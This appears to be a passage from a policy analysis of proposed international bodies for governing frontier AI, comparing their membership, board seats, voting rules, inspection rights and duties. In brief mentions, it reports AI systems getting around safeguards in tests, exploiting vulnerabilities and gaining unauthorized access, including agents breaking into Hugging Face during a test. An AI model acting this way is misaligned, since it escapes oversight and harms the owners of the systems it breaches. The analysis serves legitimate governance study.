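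Restricting the membership may not make agreement much easier either. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States, which had stayed out of the Paris statement, joined the Delhi declaration, as did China and the rest of the G7. By 24 February the declaration had 91 endorsements from countries and international organizations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). But the text was largely aspirational, and the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. A substantive statement on frontier AI would face the same objection in a group of 16, because the United States would be a member. Group size also does not explain all of the drift since Bletchley, because each summit has largely followed its host's priorities.

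Even so, Track 1 would fill a gap. The G7 invited AI executives to lunch with its leaders in June 2026, but China is not a member. The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July, brings together heads of state and technology executives, but its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, according to Tanner and colleagues. A regular meeting of American and Chinese officials with the companies building frontier systems could at least compare safety tests and agree on what counts as a serious incident, though verifiable limits on development would need something stronger.

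### What the wider track could see or change

Track 2 would have no right to see Track 1's drafts, question its members or amend their agreements. The memo does not provide for a joint session or require Track 1 to publish its papers. It recommends focusing political declarations on Track 1, so most formal commitments would come from the restricted group.

Track 2 would not control its own affairs, because the host sets its agenda and only Track 1 countries may host. The steering committee, also drawn from Track 1, can propose which countries to invite. An IAEA member without a Board seat can at least vote against the budget in the General Conference, while a country in Track 2 could only speak or decline to attend.

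Velasco and colleagues respond that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI issues, so the summit need not duplicate those institutions. They also want the summit's outcomes to address developing countries' concerns, and they want the summit to stay in regular contact with the UN by sharing information and coordinating schedules. None of these measures would require Track 1 to answer questions. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every state but has no authority to hold Track 1 to account.

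Exclusion from Track 1 would matter less than exclusion under MIRI's treaty, because excluded countries would not have to follow Track 1 agreements. That could change if members later made the group's standards a condition for buying chips or selling AI services, much as FATF's rules spread far beyond its members.

Some remedies would need no treaty. At the workshop with Swiss officials in May 2026, more than 65 participants from five regions asked for a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines, reviews between summits, and independent monitoring. They also wanted civil society to help set the agenda, according to the Global Network Initiative. Track 1 could invite comments on its draft declarations and publish written replies. It would still make the decisions, but governments in Track 2 would see the drafts in advance and could object in public.

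Nonprofits have begun to help track summit commitments. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to follow progress on past and future commitments, but it can do so only for those that governments and companies make public.

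## Two designs from governments: the Shanghai organization and the leaders' call for a UN institution

Governments produced two designs in 2026. In July, China and 28 other states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement sets out organs, voting rules and dues, but does not list controlling frontier AI among WAICO's functions. In September, Norway and Finland led a call for UN members to explore creating an institution for frontier AI, but the call describes no organs.

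### An assembly without a board

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system, although one of its functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement's main articles. A Council makes the decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. A Council session needs two-thirds of all member states present, which implies that every member has a seat and that the Council is a universal assembly. The Council considers geographical balance when it elects its chair, and no state gets a designated seat for its technical capability.

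The Council decides by consensus if it can. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. Here is how that rule would work for organizations of different sizes, assuming nobody abstains:

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that can block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
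| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

The row for three members matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide a matter, though this would happen only if the other member present abstained. A more likely problem is that the first few members to ratify could settle the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues before most signatories had a vote. The IAEA's Statute required eighteen ratifications to take effect.

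If all 38 members attended a vote, China would need twelve allies to block a decision. That is much less protection than a leading state has at the IAEA, and far less than the veto China would have under MIRI's treaty. China can accept this because the Council would have little power to do anything China disliked. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's soft organization could admit every state for the same reason.

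China would still have plenty of informal influence. It proposed the organization, hosts the headquarters and is by far the strongest AI power among the members. Money could add to this influence. Members pay dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council may also consider each country's level of development. Other governments, companies and individuals may contribute too, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. The organization may also earn revenue from joint projects.

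### Who has joined

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China Central Television. The names below come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European standards project in China. The analysis counts Russia as part of Asia.

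| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
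| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members, according to Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry. Three days earlier, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had ratified the agreement, making China the first country to do so. It needed two more ratifications to enter into force.

China is the only member with companies near the AI frontier. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates are not members. Any state may apply without meeting any criteria, and the Council votes on the application. The Council can also grant observer status to non-members, which would let a cautious government watch without committing itself.

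Magliveras expects that some governments, such as those in the EU, will never join because they already have binding AI rules. This reason seems weak because nothing in his account of the agreement would require the EU to change its law. Distrust of an organization that China leads is a more likely obstacle. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralistic or will mainly spread Chinese standards.

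### Does the Shanghai agreement cover frontier AI?

The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its purposes include addressing AI's risks together and promoting safe and trustworthy systems, which is broad enough to include frontier models. The functions are more specific:

- match members that need AI with members that can supply it
- help members build AI skills and capacity
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
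- encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem
- promote global governance of AI, in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organizations

The list of functions includes nothing on training runs, computing power or inspections. The matching service could matter most to members in practice, and it could bring Chinese suppliers many customers. Support for open-source AI would help countries that cannot afford to build their own models, but it could spread dangerous capabilities if it extended to the most advanced models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

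The members' duties are correspondingly light. They pay annual dues, and a state leaving the organization must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes. Magliveras suggests that the organization could one day issue legally binding principles on AI without a new treaty, but he cites no article that would give the Council this power. Even if the Council had it, rules on frontier AI would currently bind only one country with much frontier AI.

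The Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could set up a technical committee on frontier models, perhaps with seats reserved for states that develop them. That would bring the organization closer to the assembly-and-board design, but the committee would have little to govern without the United States.

### A call for an institution with three powers

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is barely a page long. The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September cites recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining access to real systems without permission. The leaders then make three requests:

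1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organizations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. **UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

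The request to companies is a little odd, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. That requires a law, which the signatories do not promise to pass. The request for incident reports is more practical, and would revive an idea that came from the UN's advisory body but was dropped by the General Assembly.

The third request is the closest a group of governments has come to asking for an agency like those in the academic proposals, but its wording is cautious. The leaders ask others to "explore creating" an institution, without promising to join or pay for it. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors into data centers, or just developing methods that national regulators could use.

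| | Shanghai organization | Institution in the leaders' call |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may join?** | Any state, with the Council's approval | Not specified, though UN members would explore creating it |
| **Who sits on the board, and by what test?** | No board; all members sit on the Council | Not specified |
| **Who may review what?** | No inspections among its listed functions | It would enable verification, but by unspecified means |
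| **Who is bound to what?** | Members owe dues | Not specified |
| **How are decisions made?** | By consensus, or failing that by two-thirds | Not specified |

### What it would mean to convene states at a threshold

Most assemblies, including the IAEA's General Conference, meet on a fixed schedule, however fast the technology changes between meetings. Under the leaders' call, a change in AI would trigger a meeting of states. The leaders do not explain how this would work, but any version would need at least four steps.

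To apply a capability threshold, someone has to measure the capability. If the threshold were a model's ability to break into a bank's systems without human help, evaluators would need access to the model, and probably to a version without its usual safeguards. A compute threshold would be easier to apply, because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. A capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger, but tests can confirm that a model has crossed it only once the model exists.

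**Someone has to report the result.** The developer or a national testing institute would usually know first. If neither had a duty to tell the institution, the meeting would depend on one of them choosing to report it.

Someone has to declare that the model has crossed the threshold. If a board of AI powers did this by consensus, the developer's own government could block the declaration and prevent the meeting. If technical staff did it, as IAEA inspectors report breaches, states without frontier AI would be much more likely to hear about the problem. The staff would also need protection from pressure, because their finding could move markets and embarrass a powerful government.

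The states would have to decide what to do about the model, but the leaders' call gives them no powers beyond meeting. They could compare evidence, warn banks and hospitals, and agree to fix vulnerable software before others obtained a similar model. They could not halt the model's development unless a treaty gave the assembly or the board that power.

Most countries would benefit even from a meeting that had no powers. A duty to convene would also fill a gap in the advisory body's plan, which didn't assign anyone to announce that AI had crossed a threshold.

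A meeting triggered by a model's release would come too late for some dangers, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, so the trigger would have to cover models that companies use internally. The institution would also need a rule for repeat cases. If five companies crossed the same threshold within a few months, holding five emergency meetings would probably achieve less than holding one, and governments might start sending junior officials.

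### Who signed the call

The Finnish list of 21 September includes leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, South Africa
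- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada

The statement stayed open for more leaders to endorse. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

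The signatories have some leverage, through Dutch chip-making machines and the European Commission's enforcement of the EU's AI law. But the two countries an inspector would most need to visit have not signed.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have joined both the Shanghai organization (WAICO) and the leaders' call. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in July that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In September he signed the call, which proposes a different institution. The two positions are compatible, because WAICO deals mainly with access and the call with control. Neither text yet restricts what Kazakhstan may do, so he also gave up little by supporting both.

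### Companies sign alongside governments in Paris

On 9 November, governments and AI companies signed a joint declaration in Paris that cites the leaders' call as part of its groundwork. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Dutch copy's list of urgent aims also includes "verification", which is missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy.

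Both copies list Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The Canadian copy also lists the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organization LawZero. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers appear on neither list. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to French President Emmanuel Macron.

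The signatories make three main commitments:

- **Evaluation:** they will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- **Responsibility:** developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
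- **Warning:** governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The promise about shutdowns is the most useful one for frontier AI, because it covers models that the public never sees. The promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies "where appropriate" and in line with developers' existing practices. A company that now gives evaluators little access could argue that it does not have to give more.

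The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so each country decides what the commitment requires. It adds little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft at home as long as the American scheme for frontier models remains voluntary.

The Paris signatories go less far on institutions than the leaders' call. They agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents, and they mention no assembly, board or convening of states. They give companies a larger role than almost any of the earlier designs, since the companies make commitments in their own names and not through their governments. The companies get no formal vote because there are not yet any decisions to vote on.

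Macron has suggested requiring companies to accept the Paris principles in order to get market access. This would resemble Trager and colleagues' certification plan, except that the pressure would fall directly on companies. That pressure could work on a developer that earns a lot in Europe. The principles would first have to become much more precise, because a regulator cannot fairly exclude a company for failing to do what was "appropriate".

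Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. He has also proposed an international body for technology stability, but neither text mentions it.

### A one-year deadline from Bridgetown

Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, António Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged members to develop the framework within a year.

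A year is very little time, given that the General Assembly took eleven months to negotiate the details of a non-binding panel and dialogue. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep up the pressure. The deadline does fit the UN calendar fairly well, since it falls during the session when the General Assembly is due to review the Panel and the Dialogue.

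States could also agree on a framework without creating an institution, by adopting common tests and leaving national regulators to apply them, much as the Paris signatories intend. Guterres asked for credible, independent oversight but did not say which body would provide it or who would govern that body.

The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, spoke for countries that would sit in an assembly but never on a board of AI powers. She said small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank's systems. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency, and she wants the switch to be a condition of sale.

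Her idea would give a small country a power it could use without winning a vote. It would work against a service that people in Barbados buy from abroad, as long as the company honored the contract. But it would not stop an agent running in another country from attacking a Barbadian bank, and could not switch off a downloaded model. In those cases, Barbados would still need help from the government of the country where the developer or attacker was based. A country with a small market might also struggle to get such a clause unless many countries demanded it together, which an assembly could help them do.

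The summit's own Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Guterres pointed out that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. For these countries, access and safety are hard to separate, because without computing power and trained staff they cannot test the models they import.

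### The American and Chinese positions

China presents its organization mainly as a service to developing countries. Xi Jinping called its creation a response to the Global South and a way to unite countries behind AI development and governance. In November, Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity, so that all countries could share AI's benefits. He invited more states to join and help build a "just and reasonable" system of global governance. These statements support a universal assembly in principle but contain no offer to let outsiders check Chinese frontier models.

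The United States objects to using the UN as the forum. In February, it voted against the UN's scientific panel and rejected global AI governance at the Delhi summit. A new UN institution with verification powers would go much further than that panel.

China's position may therefore be easier to reconcile with an assembly, and it voted for the UN panel. Verification is harder for both countries. China has said little about accepting it, and the United States would first have to accept that an international body has a legitimate role in requesting it. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have gone somewhat further than their government by signing the Paris declaration, while the United States appears on neither published list. Their signatures could make it easier for evaluators to be invited into laboratories, but giving inspectors a legal right of entry would still require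 the US government's consent.

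## How the designs compare on seats, review rights and binding duties

The table compares the eight cases, with a separate row for each of the two government designs. "Not specified" means that the text does not address the point.

| Design | Who may join | Board seats | Review rights | Binding duties | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four institutions (Ho and colleagues) | Varies by institution | Not specified | Possible checks on states' reports, laws or data centers | Only those that states or companies accept | Possibly consensus on key scientific documents; otherwise not specified |
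| Certification body, IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Any state may seek a certificate; membership not specified | Frontier states, other states and experts, in unspecified numbers | The IAIO audits national regulators | Regulate to the standard; in the strong version, also restrict trade with uncertified states | Not specified |
| Inspection agency, IAIGO (Christoph) | States, companies and civil society | Leading AI nations, companies and rotating members, in unspecified numbers | Regular and unannounced inspections | No unauthorized AGI development; reporting and certification | Two-thirds of weighted votes for critical decisions in the Assembly; inconsistent for the Council |
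| UN Panel and Dialogue | All UN members in the Dialogue | 40 experts on the Panel, at most two per nationality | None | None | The General Assembly appoints the Panel; the Dialogue takes no binding decisions |
| AI agency (Belfield) | Probably US allies without China | Not specified | Checks on companies and data centers, later on chips | Regulate training and track chips, or lose access to new ones | Not specified |
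| US–China treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Meant for all states; procedure not specified | The United States and China | Inspectors from both; other parties may request inspections | Limits on training, chips and research | Consensus of the two |
| Two-track summit (Velasco and colleagues) | By invitation | Track 1 members, by four loose criteria | None | None | Track 1 votes on hosts; otherwise not specified |
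| Shanghai organization, WAICO | Any state the Council approves | No board | No inspections among its functions | Dues | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of those voting |
| Leaders' call | Not specified | Not specified | Verification by unspecified means | Not specified | Not specified |

The Shanghai agreement has a clear voting rule but imposes very few enforceable duties. The certification plan and Belfield's agency impose demanding duties but have no rule for deciding who has broken them. Christoph's plan and the US–China treaty come closest to covering all of these points.

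### Who would get a seat

The designs suggest four ways to identify an AI power: how technically advanced the state is, whether it has jurisdiction over leading developers, how much computing power it holds, or whether the treaty names it. The computing power test gives different results depending on whether it sets a minimum share or ranks states.

| Test | Who would probably sit today | What would change the list |
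|---|---|---|
| Technical advancement, as judged by the outgoing board | The United States and China, then whichever others the board prefers | A new judgment by the board |
| Jurisdiction over frontier developers | The United States and China, perhaps with France and Canada if the standard is low | A company catching up, merging or moving its headquarters |
| At least 10% of the world's AI computing power | The United States, and China on most measures | New data centers, export controls or a new way of counting |
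| One of the ten largest holders of computing power | The United States, China and eight others | A few large construction projects |
| Being named in the treaty | Whoever the founders choose | An amendment |

**Technical advancement** is the test for seats that leaves the most room for argument. China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, while Switzerland and Singapore lead in AI researchers per person, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A board could defend almost any choice after the top two countries and, as at the IAEA, protect its current members' seats. But the test adapts easily because it has no numerical threshold to amend.

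**Jurisdiction** looks more objective. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on a database of notable models, attributes nearly all estimated frontier training computation to the United States and China. But the test has to specify what connects a company to a country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a company is headquartered from the country where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine of the AI supply chain positions it tracks, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam.

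A developer could have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another. The government of the headquarters country could give orders to the company's managers, and the other government could inspect the training site. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection alone establishes government control. A board meant to control training would therefore want both governments to take part, even if only one had a seat.

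### What a compute test would measure

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and data on domestic production. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States acquired 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026.

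China's share depends heavily on what one counts:

- **Just over 5%** of the computing power of leading AI chips, by owner, at the end of 2025. This figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and leaves out smuggled chips.
- **About 10%** of the computing power acquired since 2022, by location.
- **About 11%** by electrical power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.
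- **15%** of the performance of AI clusters in May 2025, according to Epoch AI.
- **About 18%** by number of chips, according to 何, because China relies more on less powerful ones.

Under a 10% minimum, China would qualify on some of these measures but not on the first. Smuggling makes the count even harder. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of its total computing power. China would have to admit having those chips to count them toward a seat.

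If AI computing power were counted by owner and companies could qualify in their own right, several American cloud companies would rank ahead of China. Each of the largest owns more AI computing power than all Chinese companies combined.

A minimum share of AI computing power would give the United States some influence over who sits on the board, because its export controls affect how many chips other countries can get. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China could then fall below the minimum and lose its seat, although the board needs China's cooperation more than almost any other country's.

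### How soon the list would go out of date

A seat requirement set at a fixed amount of computing power would go out of date fastest. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's total computing power grew at the same rate, it would increase tenfold in about two and a half years. A country with a tenth of the required amount would therefore qualify in that time, and one with a hundredth would qualify in about five years, so a board designed for two members could soon have many more.

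A minimum share does not have this problem, because it changes only when some countries grow faster than others. But it might never admit a third country. Europe 2031 lists announced data-center projects totaling almost 24 gigawatts in six countries:

| Country | Announced capacity |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
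| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

Under the same forecast, all countries outside the United States, China and Europe would together have about 11% of the world's computing power by the end of the decade. Even the United Arab Emirates would probably have only about 2%, far below a 10% minimum.

A ranking would give these countries a better chance, but the last few seats could depend on a single project. An American company's data center in the Emirates would count for the Emirates if the ranking went by location and for the United States if it went by owner. Developers announce more projects than they finish, so the ranking should count only chips already in operation.

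None of these tests would guarantee a seat for the countries that supply essential parts. Almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by one company in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI. The IAEA's rule counts producing raw materials as technical advancement, and an AI board could likewise count producing chips and the machines that make them. That would help the Netherlands get a seat, but China would find it very hard to accept one for Taiwan.

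The best arrangement is probably a mixture of named and ranked seats. The founders could name the United States and China, since the board could do little without either, and fill the other designated seats by a ranking that the staff update every two or three years. The treaty should describe the ranking in general terms and leave the exact measure to a separate document that members can change without ratifying an amendment.

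### How many votes pass a measure, and how many block it

A seat is worth little if its holder can always be outvoted. The numbers below assume that every member votes and nobody abstains.

| Body | Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of 35 | Simple majority | 18 | 18 |
| Board of 35 | Two-thirds | 24 | 12 |
| Council of two | Consensus | 2 | 1 |
| Assembly of 193 | Simple majority | 97 | 97 |
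| Assembly of 193 | Two-thirds | 129 | 65 |

Suppose 13 of the 35 board seats are designated, as at the IAEA, and the assembly elects the other 22. Under a two-thirds rule, the designated members could block any measure, even if one of them voted for it. To pass a measure, they would need the votes of at least 11 elected members. The elected members would be two votes short of passing one alone.

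Under a simple majority, the same 13 designated members would need five votes from elected members to block a measure, and 18 elected members could pass one without any designated member's support. The voting rule therefore matters about as much as the number of designated seats.

Adding enough elected seats would remove the block. A measure needs 26 votes to pass on a board of either 38 or 39, but blocking it takes 13 votes on the smaller board and 14 on the larger. An AI power negotiating a treaty would do well to ask for a guaranteed share of just over a third of the seats instead of a fixed number.

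All this assumes that the designated members vote together. If they included both the United States and China, they often would not. Under the two-thirds rule, each would need 11 other board members to block a measure, so a country could block one alone only if it had a veto.

### What happens when both organs must agree

If a measure needs two-thirds of both the board and the assembly, 12 board members could block it even if the other 181 states supported it. So could 65 assembly members, even if the board had approved it unanimously. The 54 African members would need 11 allies to reach 65, and the 52 members of the Eastern European and Western groups would need 13.

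Requiring both organs to agree protects AI powers and other states from each other, but it makes every measure harder to pass. That difficulty is useful when a measure would relax a safety limit but harmful when it would stop a dangerous training run, because opponents could block it in either organ.

A treaty could therefore require both organs to approve looser limits, but let an inspection or a temporary halt go ahead unless two-thirds of the board voted against it. On a board of 35, blocking an inspection would take 24 votes, so 12 supporters could keep it going. The OPCW's rule for challenge inspections is similar, but requires three-quarters to stop one.

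With a council of two, the assembly could break ties, since giving it a veto of its own would only add to the risk of deadlock. If the United States and China disagreed about an inspection, 129 of 193 states could order it. The suspected country could block the inspection only if at least 64 others voted with it. Neither country is likely to accept such a rule for every decision, but they might accept it for inspections if each worried more about the other's cheating than about being inspected.

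### Giving members different numbers of votes

Weighted voting gives powerful members more votes instead of more seats. Roughly a fifth of the intergovernmental organizations created after the Second World War have used it. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mostly on its financial quota, and major changes need 85% of the total vote. The United States is the only country with enough votes to block those changes alone.

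Weighting votes by computing power, the obvious choice for an AI organization, would give the United States 72% of the vote. It could then pass any measure that needed two-thirds, even if every other country opposed it. If measures required 85%, the United States would need partners, and China could block a measure with help from countries holding a little over 5% of the vote.

Suppose the organization had 193 members, divided half the votes equally and distributed the other half by computing power:

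- **United States:** 0.26% from the equal half and 36% for its computing power, or about 36.3%. It could block any measure that needed two-thirds.
- **China:** 0.26% and 5%, or about 5.3%. It would need over a hundred allies with little computing power of their own to block the same measure.
- **A state with almost no computing power:** about 0.26%.

If each state had one vote, China would need only 64 allies, so it would be worse off under this system than in an ordinary assembly, even though it has the second-most computing power. To give the two countries similar influence, a formula would have to use something besides computing power or assign them equal votes.

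The ITER fusion project, whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, weights votes by financial contribution. The EU has about 45% of the vote and no other member has more than about 10%. The weights matter only for lesser decisions, because members must agree unanimously on the budget, the choice of Director-General, new members and changes to how they share costs. This arrangement could suit a joint AI laboratory, where members pay large sums and can refuse to continue. It would suit an inspection agency less well, because a member under suspicion could block the budget.

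The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, has a 36-member Council divided into four groups, called chambers. Each member has one vote. Three of the chambers have only four members each, and they represent large consumers of the minerals, investors in seabed mining, and exporters of the minerals. Important decisions usually need a two-thirds majority of the Council and fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them, so three states in one of the small chambers can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

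An AI board could put the United States and China in a chamber of their own. Under the Authority's rule, a chamber can block a measure only if a majority of its members oppose it. In a chamber of two, both would have to oppose it, so neither country could use this rule on its own to stop an inspection of itself. If the treaty instead required a majority of each chamber to support a measure, either country could veto it alone.

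China might reject the first version because the United States has more allies and could vote with them to inspect Chinese sites. The Authority's history is also discouraging. Its rules reserve a Council seat for the country that had the largest economy when the founding convention took effect. That country is the United States, which has never joined.

Intelsat, the satellite organization founded in 1964, is a closer precedent for an organization with one dominant member. The United States could have built a satellite system alone but was willing to give up some control so that other countries would join. Under the interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without Europe. Its partners could delay a decision and argue for changes,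 but not block it indefinitely. This might work for Belfield's allied partnership, where he expects Washington to refuse any rule that could leave it outvoted, but it would not work for an agreement with China.

### One training run under four designs

Suppose a company in a leading AI state plans to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, worries that the model could help criminals attack its banks. Four of the designs are specific enough to show what would happen.

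| | Who is told? | Who may inspect? | Who can stop the run? | Can Kenya demand a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IAIO** | The company's national regulator, in advance | The national regulator, or the IAIO if the home state asks | The national regulator | No such right specified |
| **IAIGO** | The agency, through the developer's records and a hardware registry | The agency's inspectors | The Executive Council, or three of its officers in an emergency, if the home state cooperates | No such right specified, though it could raise the matter in the Assembly |
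| **Belfield's agency** | The national government, in advance | National auditors, and later the agency | The national government | No such right specified |
| **US–China treaty** | The United States and China, through the treaty's technical staff | Inspectors from both countries | The home state, which must enforce the ban; the staff can order a pause, but either founder can veto it | It can demand an explanation and request an inspection, which either founder can refuse |

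Christoph's quarterly inspections might come too late to catch this run, and for a run like this, advance notice of the training matters more than frequent visits. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a data center with 100,000 H100 chips could finish the run in a little over three weeks. The developer could start after one visit and finish long before the next, unless its records or an unannounced inspection revealed the run.

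The company might not give notice. Trager and colleagues would partly deal with this by requiring data-center operators to report customers who are training frontier models. The company would then need the operator's help to hide the run. A company that owns its data center could keep both sets of records, so a national regulator would need another source, such as a chip registry.

Under the IAIO plan, the home regulator would almost completely control what other countries learned. To explain why states might want international monitoring, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. He compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, and observed that a sign saying the building's owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. The plan offers international monitoring mainly as a service to states that lack their own regulators, but Blix's point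 applies at least as well to powerful states, which would inspect their own companies.

The plan also mentions two ways for other governments to examine foreign regulators and companies more closely. They could assess foreign regulators themselves, as the American aviation authority does. They could also require, as a condition of trade, that the IAIO or a leading state monitor a foreign company directly. Trager and colleagues warn that the second option would be controversial and might make certification less attractive. Either option would be more useful to a government with a large market than to Kenya, whose threat to refuse a product would have little effect.

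The US–China treaty gives Kenya the most explicit rights, and the accused party would have to explain itself well before the three-week run ended. But if the company were American or Chinese, its government could refuse the inspection. Kenya would then learn what that government chose to say, and might see a summary of the technical staff's evidence.

Under the other designs, Kenya could do little more than raise the matter, for example at the next UN Dialogue or, if the model crossed a capability threshold, at a meeting of states under the leaders' call.

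A modest addition to any of the four designs would help Kenya a good deal. Developers could send all members a short notice of every very large run, giving its size, location and responsible regulator. If a fixed number of states, perhaps ten, asked for a review within seven days, the staff would have to conduct one and tell every member whether the regulator had done its job. The reviewers would not have to reveal the model's design. Requiring ten states would discourage frivolous requests and still leave the decision with countries outside the board.

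### Duties that apply to everyone, and duties that few can trigger

A rule can bind every member but require action from only a few. Kenya, for example, could ratify a duty to notify others of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and go years without sending a notice. But a duty to check imported AI products would require it to act, because it imports AI.

Under the certification plan, every certified state would have to pass the required laws, but only states with large developers or data centers would have anyone to supervise. In Belfield's plan, chip-tracking duties would apply to many countries with no frontier developer, while the rules for frontier training would apply to very few countries.

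The US–China treaty would require the most of ordinary members. Each would have to enforce the research restrictions and register even chip clusters small enough for a university to own. Only the two council members would have to fund the agreement. In the Shanghai organization, every member owes dues, and having frontier AI adds no further obligation.

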